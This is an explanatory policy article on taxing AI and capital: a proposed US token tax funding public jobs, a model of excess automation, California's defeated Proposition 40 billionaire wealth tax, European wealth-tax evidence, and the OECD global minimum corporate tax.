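
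### The jobs

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would share its initials with the Works Progress Administration, which President Roosevelt set up to employ people during the Depression. It would work mostly through competitive grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and non-profit organisations. Recipients could use the money to hire people in 17 areas, including child care, health, housing, infrastructure and local news.

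The jobs would have to be full-time, meaning at least 30 hours a week, and pay at least the applicable minimum wage. They would come with health insurance comparable to what federal employees get and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A human would have to perform the main duties. The agency could spend up to a fifth of the fund each year on training.

PolicyRisk describes the jobs as open to adults generally, so they would reach graduates who have never worked, and nobody would need to find a vacancy first. Casar told the New York Times that relying on training alone during mass unemployment would be like offering "swimming lessons on the Titanic".

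The number of jobs the grants would add is less certain. If a city used a grant to pay a child care worker it would have hired anyway, the grant would not add a job. Casar's office cites the jobs programs of the 1930s as a precedent but gives no evidence on how participants fared afterwards. Researchers have, by contrast, tested both retraining and wage insurance.

Linking the tax to unemployment also creates a problem. Suppose U-4 reaches 8%, the tax rates rise, and the agency hires 3% of the labour force. U-4 then falls back to about 5% and the tax returns to its starting rates, but the agency still has to pay the people it hired, and the bill gives priority to permanent jobs. Unless the fund had built up a large reserve or AI sales had grown a great deal, the programme's success would leave it short of money. Tying the tax to an unemployment rate that counted people in the programme's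 jobs as unemployed would avoid this.

### Does the tax system favour machines?

Casar's office says the tax would help offset the tax break companies get when they automate a job. The best-known estimate of that tax break is by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, and Acemoglu summarises it in the IMF's *To reverse widening inequality, keep a tight rein on automation*. Payroll and income taxes have taken more than 25% of labour income over the past 40 years. The tax rate on equipment and software was about 15% around 2000 and has since fallen below 5%, because Congress cut taxes on high incomes, more businesses arranged to avoid corporate income tax, and depreciation rules became more generous.

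Suppose a worker and a piece of software can do the same job, and the worker and the software's owner each want $60,000 a year after tax. If taxes take 25% of what the employer pays for the worker and 5% of what it pays for the software, the worker costs $60,000/0.75 = $80,000 and the software costs $60,000/0.95 = $63,158. The employer chooses the software, although the two would cost the same without taxes. It would still choose the software if the owner wanted more than $60,000 after tax, as long as the amount was less than $76,000.

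This assumes that the worker's pay rises enough to cover her taxes. If she accepts $45,000 after tax instead, she becomes the cheaper option.

| | Pay rises to cover her taxes | She accepts less after tax |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's income after tax | $60,000 | $45,000 |
| Cost of the worker | $80,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost of the software | $63,158 | $63,158 |

Economists generally think workers bear most of a payroll tax through lower take-home pay, as Michel (2026) notes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. If so, the true effect on employers is closer to the second column than the first, although labour still becomes scarcer when people stop working because their take-home pay is too low.

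The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low and simple taxes, denies that machines have any tax advantage. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu argues that firms can deduct wages in full immediately, but have often had to spread the deduction for equipment over several years. At the 21% corporate tax rate, deducting $80,000 of wages saves the employer $16,800. Deducting $80,000 of equipment in equal parts over five years would save it the equivalent of about $15,300 today, at an interest rate of 5%. The 2025 tax law removed this difference for short-lived equipment, but firms must still spread the deduction for buildings such as offices over time.

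Muresianu is right that an employer can deduct what it spends on AI tokens just as it deducts wages. But the people who receive the money can still be taxed unequally. When a firm can deduct an investment immediately, the tax on the normal return is roughly zero, as with the cash-flow tax that Korinek and Lockwood describe, while a worker still pays tax on her wage.

Michel also disputes the size of the gap. He thinks the 5% figure mostly comes from mishandling the timing of deductions, and he cites estimates of 17% for the average federal tax on labour and between the mid-20s and mid-30s for investment. The investment estimates cover business investment in general, including profits above the normal return, so they do not show what tax a firm faces on one more piece of software. The tax system probably favours software over workers, but by less than the 25% and 5% figures suggest.

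Even if the whole gap were real, the bill would remove little of it. A 3% tax, passed on in full, would raise the cost of the software in the example from $63,158 to about $65,050, which closes about a ninth of the gap with the worker's $80,000.

### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms might automate too much even under a neutral tax system, because workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving on her wage, but when she spends less, its competitors lose sales too. Each firm therefore ignores most of the lost sales that its automation causes.

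In their model, a firm saves s on each task it automates, which is the wage w minus the cost of AI. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost wages from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

in sales. With N equal firms, the firm that automated the task bears only ℓ/N. The easiest tasks come first, so once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs an extra kα. The firm stops when

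s − ℓ/N − kα = 0.

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss and stop when s − ℓ − kα = 0.

Suppose the wage is 100 and AI costs 30 per task, so s is 70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and recover 30% of lost wages, so ℓ is 35. With seven firms and a k of 100, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although all seven would earn the most if each automated 35%. Compared with no automation, profit rises by 1.6 per task, when it would have risen by 6.1 at the 35% rate. Workers' average income falls from 100 to 54.5, instead of 75.5. The owners can all foresee this, but a firm that held back alone would still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs, without saving on its own wages.

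A tax on profits does not change how many tasks the firm automates. If the government takes 30% of profit, the firm still keeps 70% of whatever it gains from automating another task, so it stops at the same point as before. A tax on each automated task reduces the gain from automating it. The ideal tax equals the part of the lost sales that falls on competitors, ℓ(1 − 1/N), which is 30 in the example.

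| Policy | Share of tasks automated |
|---|---|
| No tax | 65% |
| 30% tax on profits | 65% |
| Tax of 30 per automated task | 35% |
| 3% tax on the price of AI, passed on in full | 64% |

The last row corresponds to the bill's starting transaction rate. The rate would need to be 100% to have the ideal effect. As AI gets cheaper, a percentage tax adds less to the cost of each task, but displaced workers still lose the same wages. The model supports a tax on automation, whereas a tax on tokens covers AI use in general, whether the AI replaces a nurse or helps her.

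The result needs several assumptions:

- Displaced workers do not recover all their income. If they moved to better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy.
- Many firms compete. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and take it into account.
- Owners spend less of their income on the industry's products than workers do. If owners spent half their profits there, firms in the example would automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%.
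- Firms can deduct all the costs of automating from their taxable profit, and the tax does not discourage them from investing at all. Otherwise a profit tax would affect their decisions.

The third assumption is the hardest to accept for a whole economy. Owners' savings can finance data centres and houses, and a central bank can cut interest rates when spending is weak. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that modelling a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others, but they do not model the investment and rate cuts that could offset this. They also say that displacement has not yet reached the scale at which the effect would be visible. It would appear as mass layoffs together with falling profits in industries with many competitors.

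In this model the bill's public jobs do more than its tax. They would make automation less harmful, though they wouldn't slow it. If the jobs let displaced workers recover 60% of their old wages instead of 30%, the industry would lose 20 in sales for each automated task instead of 35. Firms would then automate slightly more, 67% of their tasks instead of 65%, because they would lose fewer sales with each layoff. But the level of automation that is best for them as a group would rise more, from 35% to 50%.

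*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* reaches a different conclusion about timing. In its model, the government wants to help the worse-paid group of workers but can observe only what people earn. As long as office workers earn more per hour than manual workers, they can match a manual worker's income in fewer hours and collect the same benefits. AI reduces this incentive by narrowing the pay gap, so the best policy at first is to subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery. Once office pay falls so low that people consider manual jobs, the government should instead tax AI and subsidise manual work. The bill would tax AI from the start, which is too early under this model. But the model has no unemployment, so it can't be used to assess a tax whose main purpose is to pay for jobs.

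### Revenue, adoption and relocation

Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution doubt that a special tax on AI can do much. It would slow the adoption of AI but might not raise enough to improve the national debt, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. They would rather reform capital taxation as a whole, since most of AI's gains are likely to go to owners of capital. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, a response to a plan by Senator Wyden, they complain that lawmakers are choosing between taxes before deciding what a tax is for.

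Michel points out that even a 100% tax on AI spending, which one optimistic forecast puts at $1.4 trillion next year, would not cover the federal deficit. The bill has the narrower purpose of funding public jobs. If all $1.4 trillion were taxable, a 3% rate would raise $42 billion. That would employ 600,000 people, or about 0.4% of the American labour force, at $70,000 per job including benefits. Employing 5% would cost around $600 billion a year, more than 40% of the forecast spending.

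Casar answered in the New York Times interview that the tax would grow with the problem, because the government could fund more jobs as companies used more AI, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. That is a fair reply if AI replaces workers on a large scale, since AI sales might then reach several trillion dollars. A 10% tax on $6 trillion of sales would pay for the $600 billion programme. But competition could drive down the price of AI, so that companies replaced many workers while spending little on tokens. The savings would then raise those companies' profits or lower their customers' prices, and the token tax would not apply to either.

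Casar and his critics partly disagree about whether to slow AI adoption. An op-ed published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar lists slowing job losses as one of the tax's two purposes. Michel, like Korinek and Lockwood, objects to taxing what businesses use in production, and adds that the tax would leave workers with fewer good tools. In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht compares AI to ladders for people who pick coconuts by hand, and argues for making the ladders cheap and taxing the coconuts instead. A 3% tax would do little to save jobs or deprive workers of tools, but both effects would be significant at the much higher rates needed to fund mass employment.

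*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) recommends exempting businesses, which would answer the objection about production costs. But employers that replace workers are businesses, so the exemption would remove any effect on layoffs. A government has to choose whether it wants a token tax mainly to raise money or to discourage automation.

Michel also expects AI development to move abroad. This is a bigger risk with taxes on chips and data centres, which he mainly has in mind, than with a tax on sales. Irwin and colleagues argue that a government can charge a token tax where customers use AI, wherever the computers are. An American company could not then avoid the tax by buying from a foreign data centre, provided the law covered foreign sellers and officials could collect from them. But companies could still move work abroad. An insurer, for example, could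 have a foreign subsidiary process its claims with untaxed AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that governments may need to coordinate their taxes or charge them at the border.

Collecting the tax would take some work even domestically. The same sentence produces different numbers of tokens in different models and languages, and companies can misreport how many they process. Irwin and colleagues propose that cloud companies check the figures for the tax authority, since they already record how much computing their customers use. The bill avoids part of this difficulty by taxing the value of tokens rather than their number, but officials would still have to estimate a market value for tokens that nobody sells.

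The rate has some support in the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called a 3% tax on revenue from AI models a "reasonable solution to the problem", as Osmonbekov reports in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Ramzanali, who publicly backs the bill, cites a poll in which 64% of voters in closely contested states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies, though a campaign group published the poll. Republicans in Congress have shown little interest, according to a tax adviser whom Leddy interviewed. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

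### Public wages from private machines

Senator Mark Kelly's bill for an AI Horizon Fund, introduced in September, would draw on a wider tax base. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes three taxes on the largest technology companies, on their digital advertising, AI use and "excess profits". The profits tax would reach some of the income that a token tax misses when AI gets cheap. The fund would start with $30 billion from the Treasury, to be repaid over time, so it could begin before the taxes had raised much. Kelly would spend part of the money on paid routes into jobs that depend on human judgement and contact. He would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of the previous wage for 26 weeks. This would help people between jobs more than Casar's bill would, but it would do less for those with no new job to go to.

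The tax in Casar's bill is a governance measure because it takes a share of the income that machines produce, but the spending is almost entirely labour policy, because people receive the money only by working for it. The bill does not change who owns AI companies, and its jobs programme offers nothing to people who cannot work. Casar told the New York Times that he finds a small basic income for everyone "dystopic", because Americans want to contribute.

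Combining a token tax with public jobs weakens one step in the argument for treating automation as a problem of governance. Labour policy is supposed to fail under full automation because no employer will pay a person more than a machine costs. A public employer can pay more as long as it has tax revenue, and the rule that a person must do the main duties would prevent it from buying the machine instead. Suppose a child care job costs the fund $70,000 and families value the care at $40,000. The worker then earns $40,000 of that cost through her work, and the other $30,000 is a transfer. If machines could provide the same care for $10,000, the transfer would rise to $60,000, and the case for making her work for it would depend on whether she or the families still preferred a person to do the job.

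## California's vote on a billionaire wealth tax

Casar's bill would tax what AI companies sell, while California's Proposition 40 would have taxed what the state's richest people own, including their shares in such companies. It proposed a one-time tax of 5% on the fortune of every billionaire in the state. This is a wealth tax, which applies to the value of a person's property whether or not it yields income that year. The measure would have made California the first state to tax the wealth of its richest residents, but voters rejected it in November 2026 by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*).

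SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a union of health workers, sponsored the measure to replace federal health care money that Congress had cut. It chose to tax wealth because very little of a large fortune ever appears as income. In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) used company filings to follow the four richest Californians: Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Their wealth in these companies rose by $723 billion between 2019 and 2025, but they realised only 1.6% of the increase as taxable gains. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Page and Brin sold no shares in Google's parent company and received no dividends from it. The company paid each of them a salary of $1 a year, on which the state income tax was 13 cents. Emmanuel Saez advised the union without pay.

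### Who would have paid, and on what

The tax would have applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, according to the Act as reproduced in GrowSF's *Annotated Legal Text*. That was ten months before the vote, so a billionaire who moved to Texas in February would still have owed the full amount. The union had published its final text only five weeks before the residence date. Tax lawyers writing in Tax Notes (2026) called the tax retroactive, and the California Budget & Policy Center expected a court challenge. If a court had struck down the residence date, the earliest lawful date would have replaced it, and people who had left California by then might not have owed the tax.

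Tax officials would have measured each fortune on 31 December 2026. They would have counted assets anywhere in the world, minus genuine debts, but left out most pensions and any real estate the person held directly. Gifts of more than $1 million made after 15 October 2025 would still have counted.

The 5% applied to the whole fortune, not just the part above $1 billion. To avoid a jump at the threshold, the rate climbed from zero at $1 billion to 5% at $1.1 billion. Someone with $1.02 billion would have paid 1%, or $10.2 million. Someone with $1.1 billion would have paid $55 million, so the $100 million of wealth above the threshold would have added $55 million in tax.

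Listed shares have a market price, but shares in a private company may not have changed hands for years. The Act valued a stake in such a company at

V = s × (B + 7.5P),

where s is the fraction of the company that the person owns, B is its book value (assets minus debts in the accounts) and P is its average yearly profit over up to three years. A loss counted as zero. This formula would give a very low value for a young AI company that spends heavily and makes no profit, so the Act added a minimum. The company could not be worth less than investors had paid for it in any funding round of the previous two years, unless the owner had clear and convincing evidence that this figure was much too high.

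### A founder with $10 billion in unlisted shares

Suppose a founder owns 10% of an unprofitable AI company with a book value of $15 billion. Under the formula, her stake is worth $1.5 billion. But investors recently valued the company at $100 billion, so her stake counts as $10 billion and she owes $500 million. She has a few million dollars in the bank and no listed shares.

If she sells shares to pay, she also owes tax on the gain, at up to 23.8% to the federal government and 13.3% to California. Assuming the shares cost her almost nothing, she has to find buyers for about $795 million of them, or 8% of her stake, to have $500 million left after those taxes.

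The Act offered two ways to pay later. She could pay $100 million a year for five years, with a charge of 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance, which would add $75 million. Or she could open a deferral account, available to people whose tax bill exceeded the value of all their listed assets. She would pay nothing until she took money out of the shares, when she would owe 5% of whatever she withdrew. She would still owe the tax if she left California, and her estate would have to settle it when she died.

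| Total wealth tax paid | Shares keep their value | Shares triple | Shares fall by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once in 2027 | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Five instalments | $575 million | $575 million | $575 million |
| Deferral account, once she has sold everything | $500 million | $1,500 million | $50 million |

The deferral account largely solves her cash problem and protects her if the AI boom ends badly. In effect, the state would hold a 5% interest in her shares. But the state might wait decades for the money, which the union wanted for hospitals that were already losing federal funds.

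Her voting rights could have caused more trouble. Founders often keep special shares with extra votes, and the Act presumed that a person's share of a private company was at least as large as her share of the votes. If the founder had 30% of the votes, officials would start by valuing her stake at $30 billion and her tax at $1.5 billion, which is 15% of her shares' actual value. She could contest this with a certified appraisal, but again she would need clear and convincing evidence. The Tax Foundation warned that appraisals carried their own risks and that the inflated figure would carry over into the deferral account. This seems a flaw in the drafting, since the Act could have stopped founders from hiding wealth in unusual share classes without presuming that ownership matched voting power.

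AI companies also change in value unusually fast. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in its February 2026 funding round and $965 billion in its next round, in May. The tax on a 1% stake would have risen from $190 million to about $480 million in less than four months. Founders therefore had a reason to postpone funding rounds until 2027. Boll and colleagues found no sign of such delays in total investment. Californian start-ups received 81.6% of American start-up investment in the first half of 2026, compared with 60.3% in 2025 and an average of 47.7% from 2006 to 2024. But a few huge AI deals account for the rise, so delays by smaller companies would not show up in the totals.

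### $100 billion, or a loss

The sponsors said the tax would raise about $100 billion. The main opposing estimate came from economists at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and opponents quoted it throughout the campaign. Liberty Lens' *The Fiscal Losses from California's Billionaire Tax Act* explains how the economists got from the sponsors' figure to their own.

| Step | Result |
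|---|---|
| 5% of $2.19 trillion, the sponsors' starting point | $109.5 billion |
| Sponsors' estimate, after 10% for avoidance | about $100 billion |
| Hoover: 5% without people who had left earlier and without homes | $94.2 billion |
| Also without six people who announced that they had left in late 2025 | $67.5 billion |
| Also without people who left quietly | about $40 billion |
| After subtracting future income tax from everyone who left | −$24.7 billion |

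The first correction rightly removed Larry Ellison of Oracle, who had left California years before and accounted for $12.3 billion of the sponsors' estimate. But his removal no longer explains much of the disagreement, because rising share prices have offset it. Boll and colleagues exclude Ellison and still estimate $104 billion, using fortunes as of July 2026.

The dispute over the six departures is largely about Page and Brin, who held almost a quarter of all the wealth in question and had both begun to cut their ties with California. Under state law, buying a house in Florida is not enough to change a person's tax residence. Boll and colleagues think Brin very probably remained a resident, since he still worked at Google in Silicon Valley, while Page might have left in time. Their revenue estimate would fall to $89 billion if Page and three less wealthy billionaires had escaped the tax.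 A court would have had to decide who was still a resident, and its ruling on a single man could have changed the revenue by more than $10 billion.

The last step in the table matters most because it turns a gain into a loss. Billionaires who leave stop paying California income tax, and the Hoover economists assumed that this loss would be permanent. A loss of $1 billion a year totals $5 billion if it ends after five years. If it never ends, its present value is $67 billion at a discount rate of 1.5%, which Boll and colleagues say the Hoover study used. With $40 billion in revenue from the wealth tax, the state would gain $35 billion overall in the first case and lose $27 billion in the second.

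In the state's official forecast, *Proposition 40 Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the tax would raise tens of billions of dollars and might reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. It did not say how long the loss would last, so its figures are compatible with either a net gain or a net loss. CalTax, a taxpayers' association that opposed the measure, cites a much higher estimate of the yearly loss, $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion. Boll and colleagues reply that this estimate assumes the richest founders report far more income than they do. They estimate that all of California's billionaires pay a total of about $3 billion a year in income tax.

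David Gamage, a law professor who helped write the measure, accused the Hoover economists of bad faith for assuming that people would leave permanently over a one-time tax, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Will California's Billionaire Tax Pay Off?* He pointed out that recent taxes on high incomes in Massachusetts and on capital gains in Washington had raised more than predicted. The Hoover economists answered that temporary taxes in California tend to stay. Voters approved a temporary income tax increase on high earners in 2012, later extended it to 2030, and extended it indefinitely on the day they rejected Proposition 40.

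Billionaires thus had good reason to expect another wealth tax. But if they would leave for that reason, an estimate should also count the revenue from the later taxes. The Hoover calculation includes the permanent departures but only one round of wealth tax revenue, which makes a net loss look more likely than it was.

### The campaign and the vote

Much of the wealth that the union wanted to tax came from AI. The fortunes of California's billionaires grew from $843 billion at the end of 2022 to $2,055 billion three years later, which Boll and colleagues attribute to the AI boom. Technology accounts for 73% of the total. Yet neither side mentioned AI in its arguments in the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Proposition 40 Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*. Supporters wrote about hospitals, President Trump's health cuts and billionaires' low taxes. Opponents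 wrote about lost revenue and warned that politicians would extend the tax to ordinary people's savings. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Californians would vote on a tax presented as a response to automation.

AI and technology fortunes did help to pay for the opposition. Sources differ on how much it spent:

- Poston (2026), in *Who are the billionaires behind the $304 million effort*, gave a figure of $304 million four days before the election.
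- The main committee against the tax raised more than $333 million, according to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026).
- Hwang puts billionaires' spending at $378 million.

Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (Hong, 2026). Brin alone gave over $100 million. Supporters put his fortune at nearly $300 billion, so the tax would have cost him up to $15 billion, and his donation was less than 1% of that. Trammell and Patel fear that concentrated wealth brings political power, and a campaign in which it made financial sense for one man to spend $100 million is a fair example.

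Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the measure, as did the state's main teachers' union, its medical association and Planned Parenthood. In June the union behind the measure had offered to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still considered the tax fundamentally flawed. A survey of voters found that most people under 30 supported it, while about seven in ten of those aged 65 or over voted no. Voters with household incomes below $100,000 a year split about evenly.

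Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. The extension they approved applies to incomes above $371,000 and pays for education. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million and that Colorado adopted higher rates for higher earners. People may find it fairer or safer to tax income than wealth. But the campaigns in Washington and Colorado also spent far less, so these results can't show how much of the difference came from the tax base and how much from campaign spending.

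The bigger setback for supporters may be Proposition 42, which Newsom and several billionaires backed. It bans the state from introducing taxes on personal financial assets, and legislators cannot override it. It passed narrowly, with 51.6% in favour as of 9 November, when the wealth tax's defeat became clear. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it would now have to persuade voters to undo the ban as well. An income tax cannot easily replace the wealth tax, because the largest fortunes produce so little taxable income.

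### What wealth taxes in Europe have done

Several European countries have taxed wealth every year for decades, but most countries that tried a modern wealth tax later repealed it. The Hoover Institution's *Wealth Taxation* blames complicated administration, capital flight and low revenue. Saez and Zucman (2019), in *Progressive Wealth Taxation*, accept much of this but blame the design of the taxes. Rich people could escape them by moving to another country or hiding money abroad. The taxes started at fairly low levels of wealth, so they also hit people with a valuable house or business but little cash. Tax offices relied on people to report their own wealth. Governments responded to complaints by exempting business assets, the form in which most very large fortunes are held.

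Proposition 40 followed their advice by setting a very high threshold and allowing almost no exemptions. It could do less about people moving away, because a state loses most of its power to tax people once they leave, whereas the federal government taxes American citizens wherever they live.

The best-known estimate of how taxable wealth responds to a wealth tax comes from Switzerland, where each canton sets its own rate. Brülhart and colleagues compared cantons as their rates changed. According to Boll and colleagues' summary of the study, a tax one percentage point higher reduced taxable wealth by 43%. Only about a quarter of this reduction came from people moving. The rest came from lower saving, changes in asset prices and changes in reporting among those who stayed.

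This distinction makes a large difference to how much a yearly tax could raise. Let e be the percentage of the tax base that disappears for each percentage point of tax. A small increase in the rate τ brings in more from the wealth that remains and loses the tax on the wealth that disappears. With the rate as a percentage, the two balance when

τ = 100 / e.

Counting only migration, e is about 10, and revenue peaks at a tax rate of 10% a year. Counting the whole Swiss response, e is 43, and revenue peaks at 2.3%. Boll and colleagues use the lower e because they think Proposition 40 left few other ways to avoid the tax, but nobody has tested that assumption on a private AI company.

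The Swiss figure also helps to explain the Hoover estimate. With an e of 10, half the tax base would leave if the 5% tax were charged every year. But a single payment of 5% costs about as much as a permanent tax of 0.2% a year, at a discount rate of 4%, so the same e implies that only 2% would leave. The Hoover estimate of quiet departures is reasonable only if billionaires expected to pay the tax repeatedly.

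Studies of the Nordic countries provide more evidence on reporting and saving. In Sweden, David Seim found that more taxpayers than expected reported wealth just below the level at which the tax began. The effect was small and came mainly from what people reported. In Denmark, Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues studied a 1989 reform that cut the top rate from 2.2% to 1%. Taxable wealth grew faster among people who gained from the cut than among similar people who did not, especially among the very rich. In Norway, Marius Ring compared households on either side of boundaries where the tax office's formula gave similar houses different values. Households whose homes were valued higher, and who therefore owed more wealth tax, saved more than their neighbours, apparently to offset the tax.

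The Danish and Norwegian results are opposite, but they concern different people. A household with a house and some savings may need a certain sum for retirement and has to save more if the state taxes part of it, while someone with a hundred times as much has no such target.

Wealthy people seem more likely to leave when they don't have to move far. When every Spanish region except Madrid brought in a wealth tax, the number of wealthy taxpayers in Madrid rose by 7.5% relative to the other regions, which implies an e of 8 to 10. Some of them only claimed to live there, using a second home. The response looks weaker between countries. Jakobsen and co-authors estimated that in Sweden and Denmark, one more percentage point of wealth tax reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run. California is more like the Spanish case, since a billionaire can move to Nevada without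 changing country or language.

The closest American evidence concerns state estate taxes. Moretti and Wilson found that having one, at an average rate of 8.25% for billionaires, reduces the number of the 400 richest Americans who die in the state by 35%. If the effect is proportional to the rate, a 5% tax would drive away 21%. But people can plan for an estate tax over many years, and Proposition 40 gave them weeks. The effect was also smaller among younger billionaires, who still have companies to run.

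France has rejected a different design. The economist Gabriel Zucman, who wrote both studies of wealth taxes with Saez, proposed that people with at least €100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. Because this is a minimum, taxes they already pay would count toward it. Someone with €200 million who pays €1 million in other taxes would owe another €3 million. French lawmakers voted the plan down in October 2025, according to Prospect's *Gabriel Zucman* (2026). Bernard Arnault, the country's richest man, had accused Zucman of wanting to destroy the French economy. Zucman would address the threat of emigration with an exit tax, or a rule that people remain taxable for some time after they leave. A national government can adopt such rules much more easily than California can.

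### If most income came from capital

These studies compare people who face a higher tax with others in the same economy who face a lower one. This is a good way to measure avoidance and migration, but it cannot show what happens to wages or growth if a tax leaves the whole economy with fewer machines, because both groups would be affected. Albrecht and the supporters of a capital tax disagree mainly about that effect. The studies also cover mostly millionaires, in economies where most people lived from wages.

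Migration could become a bigger problem than estimated. Boll and colleagues expect Brin and Zuckerberg to count as Californians because they go to work in Silicon Valley, but if AI ran their companies, they could live anywhere.

A permanent tax would also shrink the fortunes it depends on. Boll and colleagues allow for this with d, the number of years for which the average fortune has been paying. The rate that raises the most money in the long run is then, as a fraction of wealth,

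τ = 1 / (1 + d + e).

California's billionaires have been on the *Forbes* list for about 15 years on average, weighted by wealth, so d is about 15. With an e of 10, the rate that raises the most revenue is 1/26, or 3.8% a year. The average is this low because new fortunes keep replacing old ones. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop under full automation, when few people could build a fortune from nothing. If the average fortune had been taxed for 50 years, the revenue-maximizing rate would fall to 1.6%. A government that wanted to break up old fortunes might still choose a higher rate and accept less revenue.

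Even a successful tax on billionaires would raise little compared with the wages it might have to replace. Boll and colleagues calculate that a permanent 1% tax would collect 88% of what it would raise if no billionaires left the state. On fortunes of $2.3 trillion, that is about $20 billion a year, or roughly $900 for each of California's 22.5 million families. Giving every family $20,000 a year at that rate would require either taxable fortunes about 22 times as large or a tax that also covered many people who are not billionaires.

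## The global minimum tax on companies

A billionaire has to move to escape a state's wealth tax, but a multinational company can move its profits and leave its staff where they are. For example, it can transfer its software or patents to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them. To discourage this, a growing number of countries have since 2024 applied a global minimum tax of 15% to the profits of large companies. The OECD led the negotiations, and more than 135 countries and territories agreed on the plan in October 2021. It is the closest existing tax to the worldwide tax on capital that Trammell and Patel propose, although it is a flat tax on companies and theirs would rise with a person's wealth.

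### Why countries undercut each other

Suppose country A's companies make a total of $1 billion in profits, country B's companies make the same, and all of them can book their profits in either country. Both countries tax profits at 25%, so each collects $250 million. If A cuts its rate to 15%, the companies book all $2 billion there, and A collects $300 million while B collects nothing. B can win the profits back by charging 14%, which would bring in $280 million, and A then has a reason to charge 13%. Each cut raises revenue for the country that makes it. But if the two end up sharing the profits at a rate of 5%, each collects only $50 million.

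Economists call this tax competition. Real companies cannot move all their profits this easily, so rates fall more slowly than in the example. A small country with few profits of its own has the strongest incentive to cut its rate. If B had no companies, a 1% tax on A's $1 billion would still bring it $10 million.

A minimum rate of 15% removes a country's incentive to tax companies at a lower rate. If companies owe 15% wherever they book their profits, a country cannot attract them by charging 5%, though it can still undercut a neighbour that charges 25%.

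### How the top-up works

The tax applies to multinational groups with a yearly revenue above €750 million. A group calculates its effective tax rate separately for each country where it operates. If the rate in a country is below 15%, the group owes

top-up tax = (15% − effective rate) × (profit − exclusion).

From 2033 the exclusion will be 5% of the group's payroll in that country plus 5% of the value of its physical assets there. Until then the percentages are higher and fall gradually. Suppose a group books $100 million of profit in a haven that taxes it at 5%, and has a total of $20 million of payroll and buildings there. Under the 2033 percentages, the exclusion is $1 million, so the group owes a top-up of 10% of the remaining $99 million, or $9.9 million, in addition to the $5 million it already pays.

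Three rules determine which country collects the $9.9 million. The second applies only if the haven does not charge the top-up itself, and the third only if the parent company's country does not charge it either. The last column shows how the rules have applied to groups with an American parent since January 2026.

| Rule | Who collects | Most groups | American groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic top-up tax | The country where the group books the profit | Yes | Yes |
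| Income inclusion rule | The parent company's country | Yes | No |
| Undertaxed profits rule | Other countries where the group operates, according to its staff and physical assets there | Yes | No |

This design lets the tax work without every country's agreement. If a haven refuses to charge the top-up, another government will collect it, so the company saves no money and the haven has a reason to collect the tax itself.

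*Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) reports that the tax havens Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda all expect large gains in revenue from the minimum tax, and that Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10% of multinational companies were leaving the island because of the tax increase. Ireland expects the tax to bring in €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term, according to *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost* (The Irish Times, 2026).

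### Revenue so far

The OECD estimated in July 2026 that the tax had raised €79 billion to €109 billion in its first year, or 2.4% to 3.4% of the world's corporate tax receipts, according to the radio station WDEZ. An earlier OECD forecast was 6.5% to 8.1%, or roughly €210 billion to €260 billion. The Cato Institute's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* argues that the forecast used old data that overstated profit shifting, assumed that nearly every country would join, and ignored the exemptions that any political compromise would need. About 55 countries have started to implement the tax. Revenue could still grow because some havens began charging the tax only in 2025, but the American exemption will reduce revenue from 2026.

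Ireland's €5 billion is about 5% of the worldwide first-year estimate, though Ireland has less than 0.1% of the world's people. The money goes first to the country where a company books its profits, which may not be where its workers or customers are. In an article that Speck quotes, the tax lawyer Andrew Leahey argues that the tax's success should be judged by whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profits, rather than by how much revenue havens collect.

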